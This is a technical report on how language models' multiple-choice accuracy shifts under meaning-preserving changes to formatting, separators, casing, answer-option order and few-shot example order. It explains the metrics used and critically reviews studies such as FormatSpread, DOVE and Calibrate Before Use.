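# Sensitivity of Language Models to Meaningless Formatting and Answer-Order Changes

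## What is varied, and how the effect is measured

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to give a different answer when its input changes in wording or layout. This report covers changes that don't affect the meaning of the input, such as swapping a colon for a dash, putting a heading in capitals, or listing the same answer options in another order. Researchers mostly study these changes with multiple-choice tests, because a program can check whether two answers are the same.

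Here is one such question, laid out roughly as a test program would send it to a model:

```
Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
A. Iron
B. Mercury
C. Copper
D. Tin
Answer:
```

A second format, with the options in the same order:

```
QUESTION - Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
(I) Iron
(II) Mercury
(III) Copper
(IV) Tin
ANSWER -
```

And the first format again, with a second option order:

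```
Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
A. Tin
B. Iron
C. Copper
D. Mercury
Answer:
```

A careful reader would treat all three as the same question. Someone who knows that mercury is the liquid one looks for the mark beside it and replies B, II or D. The mark differs and the answer doesn't. (Someone who doesn't know has to guess, and may well guess by position, so even a person's consistency depends on knowing something.)

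### How a model receives a question and answers it

A language model predicts text by computing a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or a space, and OpenAI estimates that English text averages about four characters per token. A separate program, the tokenizer, first converts the text into a list of token numbers, which is the model's only input.

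Spaces and capitals change the list of tokens a model receives. The word "red" can be encoded differently in lower case, with a capital, and with a space in front. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives an example that matters for multiple-choice tests. In Meta's Llama 3.1, the letter D is token 35 by itself and token 423 with a space before it. The model receives two different numbers for what a person sees as the same letter, and any likeness between them has to come from training. Colons, dashes and line breaks are also processed as tokens, just as words are, because the model has no separate input for layout. So nothing in an ordinary model's input guarantees that two equivalent formats lead to the same answer.

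Many experiments use few-shot prompting, in which the tester places a few solved questions before the one to be answered. The prompts in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) are typical. Each has an instruction, then the solved examples, then the new question in the same format with its answer field left empty. If the option labels change from A and B to I and II, they also change in the instruction and examples so that the prompt still makes sense.

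The examples matter most for base models, which are trained only to predict text. A base model may follow a question given without examples with another question, because exam papers list questions one after another. Instruction-tuned models are also trained on requests and suitable replies, and they usually answer without examples. Some developers release both versions of a model, such as Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, so researchers can compare them.

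There are two common ways to get an answer out of the model. Under likelihood scoring, the tester looks only at the probabilities of the permitted labels and takes the highest:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(t \mid S)$$

where $S$ is the whole prompt. This takes one run of the model and always yields a valid option, even if the model would have written something else. Suppose the next token is "The" with probability 0.6, "B" with 0.05, and each other letter with less. The recorded answer is B.

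In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a reply, and a program or a second model extracts the chosen option from it. A reply can fail to name any option, so a new format can lower the score without making the model switch options. Testers of commercial models often have to use this method because, as *Mind the Gap* notes, the companies do not expose the full set of next-token probabilities.

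### Four kinds of change

Spacing and separators are the characters between a field name and its text, or between one field and the next. For example, a prompt can use "Answer:" or "Answer -", and can separate fields with a line break or a semicolon. Changes in casing and label style turn "Answer" into "ANSWER", or "A." into "(A)", "1." or "I.". Both kinds of change affect the prompt's format without moving its content.

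Changing the order of few-shot examples keeps the same solved questions but presents them in a different sequence. Four examples can be ordered in 24 ways and eight in 40,320, so experimenters usually test only a sample of the orders.

The last kind of variation is option order. Four options allow 24 orders, but researchers often test only the four rotations, which put every option in every place once. They usually keep the letters in place and move the contents, as Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) did in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*. Each option that moves then gets both a new place and a new letter. If the model's answer changes, the cause could be position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in the list, or label bias, a preference for it because of its letter. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change letters and places separately, for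 example by keeping the options in order and labelling them D, C, B, A.

### When a change is meaningless

A change is meaningless if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still holds all the information needed to find it. Gupta and colleagues justify this standard by comparison with human test-takers, since a true expert should get the same score on a test whatever order its answers are in. In models, this property is called order invariance, and Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of it in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. In the strong form, every option keeps exactly the same probability under every order. Most experiments check the weaker form, which requires only that the winning option stay the same.

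Typos and paraphrases alter the wording, so they fall outside the definition or are at least open to dispute. For the same reason, Sclar and colleagues change the casing of field names but never replace them with synonyms. Changing the casing or spacing inside the content can also change its meaning. "Polish" and "polish" are different words, and in Python the spaces at the start of a line are part of the program.

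Option order has harder borderline cases because some options refer to others. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) gives the example of an option stating that both B and D are correct, which may become false when the list is shuffled. "All of the above" no longer makes sense if it is moved to the top. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) counted 78 questions with an option of this sort in their sample from MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects. That option was the correct answer in 41 of them, and in 37 of those 41 it was at D. These questions could therefore make a model do unusually well or badly when the answer is D, even if the model has no preference about position.

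Some test items cannot be shuffled freely because their wording depends on the order of the options or images. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a test of Portuguese law, left a question as written if any option cited another by letter. If the last option was "none of the above" or "all of the above", it kept that option last and shuffled the rest. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026), which studied models that take images as well as text, excluded 52 of the 70 items in one dataset because the question or its options referred to an image by its place in the sequence.

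*A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) lists 31 guidelines drawn from textbooks and research, one of which is to put answer options in logical or numerical order. Changing 0, 1, 2, 3 to 2, 0, 3, 1 removes no information and keeps the same correct answer, so it meets the definition of a meaningless change. But it also removes the convenience of a sorted list, and a lower score after the shuffle might partly reflect that loss. It is therefore better to compare two shuffled orders with each other than to compare a shuffled order with the original.

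### The measures

Take $N$ questions and $K$ versions of the prompt, $p_1, \dots, p_K$, which differ only in format or order. Let $a_i(p_k)$ be the option the model chooses for question $i$ under version $k$, and $g_i$ the correct option. Accuracy under one version is the share of questions answered correctly:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(p_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i(p_k) = g_i\right]$$

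where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Performance spread, a term from FormatSpread, the tool that Sclar and colleagues built, is the gap between the best and the worst version, usually given in percentage points:

$$\mathrm{Spread} = \max_k \mathrm{Acc}(p_k) - \min_k \mathrm{Acc}(p_k)$$

Adding a version to a set can widen the spread and can never narrow it, so a spread over 10 formats and a spread over 500 are not directly comparable. It also depends on two extreme versions, which may both be freaks. The standard deviation uses all of them:

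$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mathrm{Acc}(p_k) - \overline{\mathrm{Acc}}\right)^2}$$

with $\overline{\mathrm{Acc}}$ the mean accuracy over the $K$ versions. A model can have a wide spread and a small $\sigma$ if one odd format does badly and the rest agree.

Both numbers compare total scores. The flip rate compares answers question by question:

$$\mathrm{Flip} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i(p_k) \neq a_i(p_l) \text{ for some } k, l\right]$$

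Answers have to be compared by the content of the chosen option, not by its letter. As Ok, Park and Lee (2026) point out in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, a model that replies A under every rotation of the options has flipped its answer, since A labels a different option each time.

Some papers use a pairwise flip rate, which is the share of pairs of versions that disagree, averaged over questions. The two measures can differ a lot. If a model gives the same answer under five of six orders and another under the sixth, the formula above counts the question as a full flip, but the pairwise rate is one third because only 5 of the 15 pairs disagree. Paruchuri and colleagues prefer the stricter count because a user cares whether the answer can change at all. Like the spread, the stricter count cannot fall as more orders are tested.

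Chance can also produce flips. A model that samples its tokens at random may change its answer when it receives the same prompt twice, and answers from commercial services sometimes vary even with the randomness turned down. To estimate how much the order contributes, Paruchuri and colleagues send the prompt six times in one order, measure the flip rate among those repeats, and subtract it from the flip rate across six different orders.

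Worst-case accuracy counts a question only if the model gets it right under every version:

$$\mathrm{Worst} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i(p_k) = g_i \text{ for all } k\right]$$

Worst-case accuracy is usually lower than the accuracy on the worst single version, because the model can miss different questions under different versions. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of this kind to distinguish between two models that average accuracy can't tell apart: one that always gets the same half of the questions right, and one that gets every question right half the time. Both have an average accuracy of 0.5, but worst-case accuracy is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second.

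### Ten questions, two orders

Suppose a model takes a ten-question test twice, with the options in a different order the second time.

| Questions | First order | Second order | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | right | wrong | 2 |
| 8 and 9 | wrong | right | 2 |
| 10 | wrong | wrong, same option | 0 |
| Total | 7 right | 7 right | 4 |

Accuracy is 70% with both answer orders, so the spread and standard deviation are zero. These scores don't show that four of the ten answers changed, a flip rate of 40%. Worst-case accuracy is 50%. A stable answer can also be wrong, as on question 10, where the model gave the same wrong answer both times.

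Exact cancellation like this is contrived, but flips should nearly cancel if they have no preferred direction. If 400 of 1,000 questions switch between right and wrong, each independently and with even odds of going either way, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 20 questions, or 2 percentage points, even though the flip rate is 40%.

A model can get a question right under one answer order and wrong under another only if its answer changes. Ok and colleagues show that its accuracies under two orders therefore cannot differ by more than the flip rate, the share of questions whose answer changes. A large spread in accuracy means that many answers flipped, but a small spread is only weak evidence that few did.

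### What the measurements are for

Researchers study what a model's dependence on formatting and answer order shows about how it reaches an answer, and whether this dependence shrinks in larger models or when models reason before answering.

A flip alone is weak evidence of how a model reaches an answer, because it could have several causes. The model might have given two options nearly equal probability, so that a trivial change reversed their order. It might favour a certain letter or position regardless of which option is there. Or it might favour the right option but fail to express it in the required format. If near-ties are the cause, flips should occur mainly where the top two probabilities are close. If the model favours a letter or position, the changed answers should cluster there. If it fails to express its choice, the flips should depend heavily on the scoring method.

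Flip rates are hard to compare across model sizes because more accurate models have less room to flip. Every question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its $K$ versions. Ok and colleagues show that if average accuracy is $A$, the flip rate cannot exceed $K(1-A)$. With four answer orders, a model that averages 95% accuracy can flip on at most 20% of questions, while at 75% accuracy the limit is 100%, which is no constraint. A larger model's lower flip rate may therefore partly reflect its higher accuracy. Testing whether it is also less sensitive to order requires comparing models at similar accuracy, or on questions that are hard for both.

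## Experiments on spacing, separators and casing

In June 2023 the AI researcher Armen Aghajanyan posted that an unreleased model scored 6 to 10 points higher on MMLU when the answer options were labeled "(A)" instead of "A". Sclar and colleagues cite that post in their October 2023 study, which they believe to be the first devoted to formatting alone. They wanted to know how much a score can vary across all the layouts an ordinary user might choose.

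### Generating equivalent formats

FormatSpread, their tool, treats a prompt as a row of fields. Each field has a name, a separator and a slot for text, as in "Passage: (text)". A small grammar sets out how to vary the parts, how to number fields that form a list, and how to join fields together. Take this prompt as the original:

```
Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
Option (A): Iron
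Option (B): Mercury
Answer:
```

To derive a new format, the program draws one value for each part that can vary:

| Part | Value drawn | The second option becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Casing of the field name | capitals | OPTION (B): Mercury |
| Space before the number | none | OPTION(B): Mercury |
| Numbering style | Roman numerals | OPTION(II): Mercury |
| Wrapper around the number | square brackets | OPTION[II]: Mercury |
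| Separator before the text | spaced dash | OPTION[II] - Mercury |
| Join between fields | two vertical bars | same, with bars on either side |

The result is a prompt on a single line:

```
QUESTION - Which metal is liquid at room temperature? || OPTION[I] - Iron || OPTION[II] - Mercury || ANSWER -
```

Two formats count as equivalent if the same rules build them from the same field names in the same order. Separators that matched in the original have to change together, and if the fields are all on one line, a line break cannot follow a field name. These restrictions exclude most layouts that nobody would type. Some odd ones remain, such as a double colon, or a full stop from the text followed directly by a semicolon from the format. The researchers counted unusual combinations like the second in less than 20% of the formats they inspected, and they saw large spreads with and without them.

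### Searching for the best and worst format

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each takes 320,000 runs of the model. FormatSpread saves most of them with Thompson sampling, a method for finding the best of many options when each trial costs something. For each format $i$ the program keeps a probability distribution over its unknown accuracy. In every round it draws one value from each distribution,

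$$\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha + S_i,\ \beta + N_i - S_i)$$

where $N_i$ is the number of questions tried so far with that format and $S_i$ the number answered correctly. It then tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions and updates the counts. A format with a poor record seldom gets the highest draw, so the program wastes few questions on it.

The starting values $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the accuracy of the original format. If that is 60%, then $\beta = 5$ and $\alpha = 7.5$, which gives a distribution with a mean of 0.6. If a format then gets 16 of 20 questions right, its distribution becomes Beta(23.5, 9), with a mean of 0.72. Half of the budget goes to finding the best format and half to finding the worst, by taking the lowest draw each time. With 51,200 runs, the method came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the runs equally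 among the formats came within 4.

### How far the scores moved

Sclar and colleagues chose 19 multiple-choice and 34 classification tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. They tested LLaMA-2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon-7B, Falcon-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5, all now old. They used the same few-shot examples in the same order for every format. Most results use likelihood scoring.

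Over ten random formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Chance alone would usually produce a spread smaller than the median. If a model answered each of 1,000 questions by tossing a coin, the best and worst of ten formats would differ by about 5 points on average. So in at least half of the settings, some formats probably raised or lowered the score systematically.

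Wider searches necessarily found wider spreads. With 320 formats and one few-shot example, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2, at an average cost of under ten dollars per task. The two models' results aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers had to use generated-answer scoring for GPT-3.5. For the open models, generated-answer scoring gave larger spreads than likelihood scoring, with medians of 12 to 28 points. The section on scoring methods discusses the claim that scoring exaggerates the effect.

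Scores differ much less between typical formats than between the best and worst ones. When the researchers tested LLaMA-2-7B on 500 formats per task, the median standard deviation was about 4 points. A randomly chosen format will usually raise or lower the score by a few points, and occasionally by many more.

### No format is good for every model

Which of two formats works better depends largely on the model, even among closely related models, which suggests that the better format isn't simply clearer. Sclar and colleagues took pairs of formats and checked whether the one that worked better for one model also worked better for a second. It did in 57% of pairs for LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, and in 61% for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, compared with 50% expected by chance.

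This matters for leaderboards, which usually give every model the same format. When one model beat another by at least 2 points under one format, the chance that it lost by at least 2 points under a different format was 14.1% for LLaMA-2-13B versus LLaMA-2-70B, and 14.0% for LLaMA-2-7B versus Falcon-7B. In 76% of the reversals between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, both the original lead and the reversed one were statistically significant.

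Single features of a format also predict little about accuracy. The researchers grouped formats that shared a feature and checked, for each task, whether the middle half of the accuracies in one group overlapped with that in another. They found no overlap in 43% of tasks for the separator after the field name, 45% for the numbering style, and only 3% for casing. Casing can still matter in a particular prompt, but its effect has no consistent direction. Putting the field names in lower case raised accuracy from 61% to 71% on one task, and putting them in capitals raised it from 37% to 44% on another.

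Accuracy also doesn't change steadily as small formatting changes accumulate. The researchers made chains of three formats, each one change away from the last, and counted how often accuracy kept rising or kept falling along the chain. It did so in about 33% of cases, the same rate you would expect if the three accuracies were in random order. A person who adjusts a prompt one punctuation mark at a time therefore can't expect steady improvement.

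### One character between examples

FormatSpread varies a whole layout, often with separators that few people use. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character between one few-shot example and the next. The paper tested 30 characters, the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols, on instruction-tuned models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, with five options per question).

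The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column, recalculated from the published score for each character, shows the spread that remains after dropping the one character that widens it most.

| Test | Model | Best | Worst | Spread | Spread without one character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (ampersand) | 18.3 | 14.3 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (exclamation mark) | 40.1 (dollar sign) | 25.0 | 17.9 |
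| MMLU | Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (exclamation mark) | 30.8 (question mark) | 29.4 | 23.2 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (exclamation mark) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.7 (line break) | 41.9 (ampersand) | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 (dollar sign) | 47.0 (full stop) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 69.7 (line break) | 59.2 (question mark) | 10.5 | 2.6 |
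| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-70B | 69.8 (backtick) | 67.2 (opening bracket) | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4 (exclamation mark) | 22.3 (question mark) | 29.1 | 27.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6 (exclamation mark) | 77.6 (underscore) | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Gemma-2-9B | 81.4 (line break) | 65.0 (question mark) | 16.4 | 2.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 74.9 (exclamation mark) | 35.0 (question mark) | 40.0 | 36.9 |

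The paper's summary lists the hash as Qwen's worst character on MMLU, with a spread of 23.5 points, but its full listing shows a lower score for the dollar sign. The abstract gives the MMLU effect as "±23%", but this is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, not 23 points either side of an average.

The last column distinguishes spreads caused mainly by one character from those caused by many. Gemma's spread of 16.4 points on CommonsenseQA comes almost entirely from the question mark, and the scores for the other 29 characters lie within 2.4 points of one another. On MMLU, every model's scores are scattered, and no single character accounts for the spread. Llama-3.1-70B's scores on CommonsenseQA are the most scattered.

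Its scores there are also strangely low. The 70B model averages 52% over the 30 characters, while Qwen, a tenth of its size, averages 82%. Llama is unlikely to know so much less about everyday life. Su and colleagues note that they did not design their set-up to get the best score from any model. Their published settings omit the space that the test software normally puts between "Answer:" and the letter, and they place all the examples and the question in one user message. These choices are the same for every character, so they can't explain the differences between characters. But they may have made the prompt unfamiliar to the models, so that a small cue about its structure matters more than usual.

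The abstract also claims that changing this character can put any model in the lead, but the listed MMLU scores support a weaker claim. When the three smaller models all get the same character, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma with the other 5. Llama-3.1-8B can lead only if each model gets a different character, which would make the comparison unfair.

Adding more few-shot examples did not remove the effect. The researchers tested two to ten examples on Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' messages by topic, and replaced the topic names with arbitrary codes so that the model had to learn the categories from the examples. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples.

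### GPT-4o and the question mark

GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, 45.6 points, from 78.6% with the "at" sign to 33.0% with the question mark. Excluding the question mark reduces the spread to 29.7 points, and also excluding the colon (48.9%) reduces it to 17.6. This is about the same as the spread for the open models, so GPT-4o is probably not exceptionally fragile.

The two outliers may be partly due to how the software extracted the answers. Su and colleagues used generated-answer scoring for GPT-4o and extracted the letter from each reply with a search pattern. The standard pattern failed, so they wrote another. The new pattern accepts a letter at the start of the reply or after words like "the answer is", but only if the letter is followed by a full stop, a space or the end of the text.

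With a question mark as separator, every solved example ends in something like "Answer:B?". A model that copies this format will reply "B?", and the software will find no answer. The same would happen with "B:" and "B!". GPT-4o scored lowest with the question mark, the colon and the exclamation mark, but scored an ordinary 72% with the full stop, which the software accepts. The exclamation mark result especially suggests that the software is the cause, because that character was among the best for the open models, where the software did not have to read any text.

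This is only an inference, since the paper does not report how many replies could not be read. If GPT-4o would otherwise have scored 75%, unreadable replies on a little over half of the questions would be enough to lower its score to 33%. But reading failures probably do not fully explain the question mark's poor results, because it was also the worst character for several open models under likelihood scoring.

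### Two attempted remedies

Identifying the separator in the prompt might help a model detect where one example stops and the next begins. Su and colleagues added a line before the examples to identify the character in question as the separator, and average accuracy over the 30 characters rose for all three models. In the paper's table of these gains, the labels of the two MMLU rows are swapped and two of the gains are listed under the wrong model, so the figures below are calculated from the accuracies. The spreads are calculated from the scores for each character.

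| Test | Model | Average, unnamed | Average, named | Spread, unnamed | Spread, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 63.9 | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7 | 76.5 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 49.2 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 51.5 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-70B | 68.7 | 70.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
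| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 57.8 | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7 | 83.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 52.2 | 77.8 | 40.0 | 17.9 |

Naming the separator raised the average but did not consistently make results less dependent on the character used, although the researchers describe the effect as a gain in robustness. The spread between characters fell in five of the nine rows and grew in four. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA it grew by 17 points, because naming the separator helped a great deal with some characters and hardly at all with others.

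The two largest gains in the average, 26 and 28 points on CommonsenseQA, are also hard to interpret. The MMLU prompt already had an introductory line, and the researchers only added the words about the separator. On the other two tests they added the whole line, so the prompt also mentions for the first time that a list of solved questions is coming. That may account for much of the gain on CommonsenseQA. The cleaner MMLU comparison shows gains of about 3 points for each Llama model and 14 for Qwen.

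As a second remedy, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on a public set of instructions and replies, replacing the line breaks in the chat layout with randomly chosen characters. They compared it with a copy fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The random characters did not help on MMLU, where the spread was 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and scores were about 2 points lower.

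They count this as a failure and suspect the cause was the lack of few-shot examples in the training data. But after ordinary fine-tuning the spread was already only 1.2 points, compared with 16 to 29 for the models in the main experiment, so the random characters could reduce it very little. Without scores from before the training, it is impossible to tell whether this model was never very sensitive or ordinary fine-tuning removed the problem by itself.

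### Many changes at once, and some that did nothing

Varying only one feature can't show whether its effect depends on the others. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) tested every combination of five features of multiple-choice prompts: 6 labelling styles, 7 separators between options, 6 option orders, 13 wordings of the instruction, and either no examples or five. This gave 6,552 versions of each question. They ran 7,800 questions from well-known tests through five open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and published more than 250 million outputs.

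In their most striking result, the accuracy of one model, OLMo, on HellaSwag (a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage) ranged from 1% to 99%. This range is not due to formatting alone, because the option orders include one that always puts the correct answer first and one that always puts it last. A model that always answered A would score 100% under the first and 0% under the second. The prompts also use different paraphrases of the instructions. Each accuracy is based on only 100 questions, so some of the extremes among thousands of prompts will be due to chance.

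Habba and colleagues got a fairer view of each feature by averaging over all the others. Every feature still affected scores, and the best choice again differed between models. Greek letters were the best option labels for OLMo but ranked third for Mistral. Giving models five examples instead of none narrowed the range of scores, but it remained wide on most tests.

One result from Habba and colleagues seems to conflict with the disorder that Sclar and colleagues describe. When Habba and colleagues searched for a good prompt using a limited sample of outputs, picking the best value of each feature separately and combining them worked better than choosing the best complete prompt seen so far, until the sample reached tens of millions of outputs. This method would work less well if features had no consistent effects of their own. The results probably differ because Habba and colleagues looked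 for one prompt to use across 78 datasets, where the quirks of single tasks cancel out, while Sclar and colleagues looked within one task at a time.

Prompt length is a possible confounder in all of these experiments, because a different layout usually has a different number of tokens. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) padded its prompts to make them nearly equal in length. Its index, the range of accuracy over several prompt layouts, averaged 0.391 over all prompts and 0.394 over those within 5% of each other in length. Length therefore explains very little there. (The layouts seem to differ in their instructions as well as their punctuation, so the 39 points are not a measure of formatting alone.)

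Some experiments found almost no effect. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) tested models on lists and found no notable difference between separating the items with commas, semicolons or vertical bars. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models on questions about images, using 48 combinations of option separators, punctuation and labels. On one of its datasets, MM-Bench, Google's Gemma-3 scored between 76.6% and 78.1% across the 16 combinations that used the same option separator. Qwen-2.5-VL ranked first of seven models under all 48 combinations.

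These null results come from changes inside a list whose structure stays obvious. Su and colleagues found large effects when they changed the separator between examples, where a comma or question mark can make two separate questions look like one run of text. The line break may have done so well because it keeps the examples clearly apart. It is also a familiar separator, by far the most common of the five characters they counted in the one training set they examined. But the exclamation mark, which they did not count, did just as well.

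### From the score back to the cause

The two main experiments changed only the format and kept the questions, the examples and their order the same, so if accuracy changes by 20 points, the format caused it. But accuracy measures only the model's final answers, so it doesn't show where in the model's processing the format interfered.

The 87.6-point spread that Sclar and colleagues found for LLaMA-2-70B came from a task with two choices per question, where the model scored 92% with the best format and 4% with the worst. Guessing would score about 50%, as would always picking the same label if the correct answers are evenly divided between the two. To score 4%, the model has to tell the two choices apart and then pick the wrong one nearly every time. In this case at least, the worst format preserved the information needed for the answer but reversed how the model used it.

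The same researchers also examined LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before it produced its first token. Using 100 values that summarized this state, a classifier could identify which of ten formats the prompt had used, with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks. So the model still carries information about the format when it begins to answer. When the researchers cut the summary to two values, tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart tended to have a larger spread, with a correlation of 0.42, or 0.56 when the prompt had five examples. This link is moderate at most, and it could arise because the internal state already contains the answer the model is about to give. Formats that lead to different answers would then be easy to tell apart, whatever caused the answers to differ.

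The attention test by Su and colleagues has a similar weakness. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of key-value pairs, followed by one key whose value it had to supply. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They then scored how much the answer depended on each key by removing parts of the input and measuring how the output changed. The correct key's score relative to the other keys was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces ($t = 15.59$, $p < 0.001$).

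They conclude that a good separator steers the model's attention to the right place. But their method measures how much the output depends on each key, not the attention weights inside the model. When a model looks up the right value, its output has to depend on the right key, so the score should be higher wherever accuracy is higher. Showing that attention is the cause would require changing it directly, while keeping the separator the same, and seeing whether the answer changes.

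## Experiments on the order of few-shot examples

Reordering the few-shot examples changes the sequence of tokens in the prompt but, unlike changing the separator, introduces no new ones. If the answer changes, an unfamiliar symbol can't be the cause. A model that treated the examples as exchangeable, or equally probable in any order, would give the same answer after reordering. Experiments in 2021 found that reordering often changed the answers of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

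### Four examples in 24 orders

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four solved examples, two for each label, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. On SST-2, a task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, the accuracy of guessing. With the best orders, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored above 90%, close to the 95% of a model trained on the full dataset.

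The bad orders mostly failed in the same way: the model gave one label to nearly everything. Lu and colleagues used this to pick good orders without any further labelled data. They let the model continue each of the 24 prompts, so that it wrote new reviews in the same style, and they kept the reviews but discarded the labels. Then they had the model classify all these reviews under each order and calculated the entropy of its answers:

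$$\mathrm{GlobalE} = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of reviews that received label $v$. If 90% of the answers are "positive", the entropy is 0.33. If the answers divide evenly, it is 0.69, the maximum for two labels. They kept the four orders with the highest entropy, which raised accuracy by 13% in relative terms, averaged over eleven tasks.

The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets, over runs that differ in both the examples and their order. In Subj, the model classifies sentences as subjective or objective.

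| Model | SST-2, all orders | SST-2, selected | Subj, all orders | Subj, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 58.9 (7.8) | 63.8 (5.8) | 52.1 (0.7) | 53.0 (1.3) |
| GPT-2 0.3B | 61.0 (13.2) | 78.7 (5.2) | 54.4 (7.9) | 65.8 (10.1) |
| GPT-2 0.8B | 74.5 (10.3) | 84.8 (4.1) | 56.4 (9.1) | 68.6 (6.5) |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 66.8 (10.8) | 81.8 (3.9) | 59.7 (10.4) | 70.9 (6.0) |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 78.0 (10.7) | 80.2 (4.2) | 49.1 (2.9) | 54.3 (4.0) |
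| GPT-3 175B | 93.9 (0.6) | 93.9 (0.6) | 71.2 (7.3) | 76.3 (3.5) |

A small standard deviation doesn't always mean that a model is robust. The smallest GPT-2 scores about 52% on Subj under any order because it can't do the task. The largest GPT-3 was steady on SST-2, which it found easy, but not on Subj. (To save money, the researchers gave it only two sets of examples and 12 orders.)

Good orders did not carry over from one model to another. One order gave the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 an accuracy of 88.7% and the 0.8-billion version 51.6%. Across the 24 orders, the rank correlation between the two GPT-3 models was 0.05. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the larger GPT-3 scores almost the same on SST-2 under every order, so its ranking of the orders is probably mostly chance. But Lu and colleagues also found no consistent pattern among the GPT-2 models, whose scores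 do vary widely across orders.

### Three biases

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause of the lopsided answers. With one of their SST-2 prompts, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 was 88.5% accurate when a negative example came before a positive one, but only 51.3% accurate when the two were swapped. With four examples, changing only their order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

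One of the three biases they identified is majority-label bias, a preference for the label that appears most often among the examples. It also affects open-ended questions. On a test of factual knowledge, half of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although only a quarter of the correct answers did.

Recency bias is a preference for answers near the end of the prompt. After two positive examples followed by two negative ones, the model strongly favoured "negative". After three positive examples followed by one negative, it answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time, so the last example had more influence than the three before it. On the factual test, the model gave the first two example answers each about 8 percentage points too often, and the third and fourth 14 and 16 points too often.

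Common-token bias is a preference for words that are frequent in the training text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

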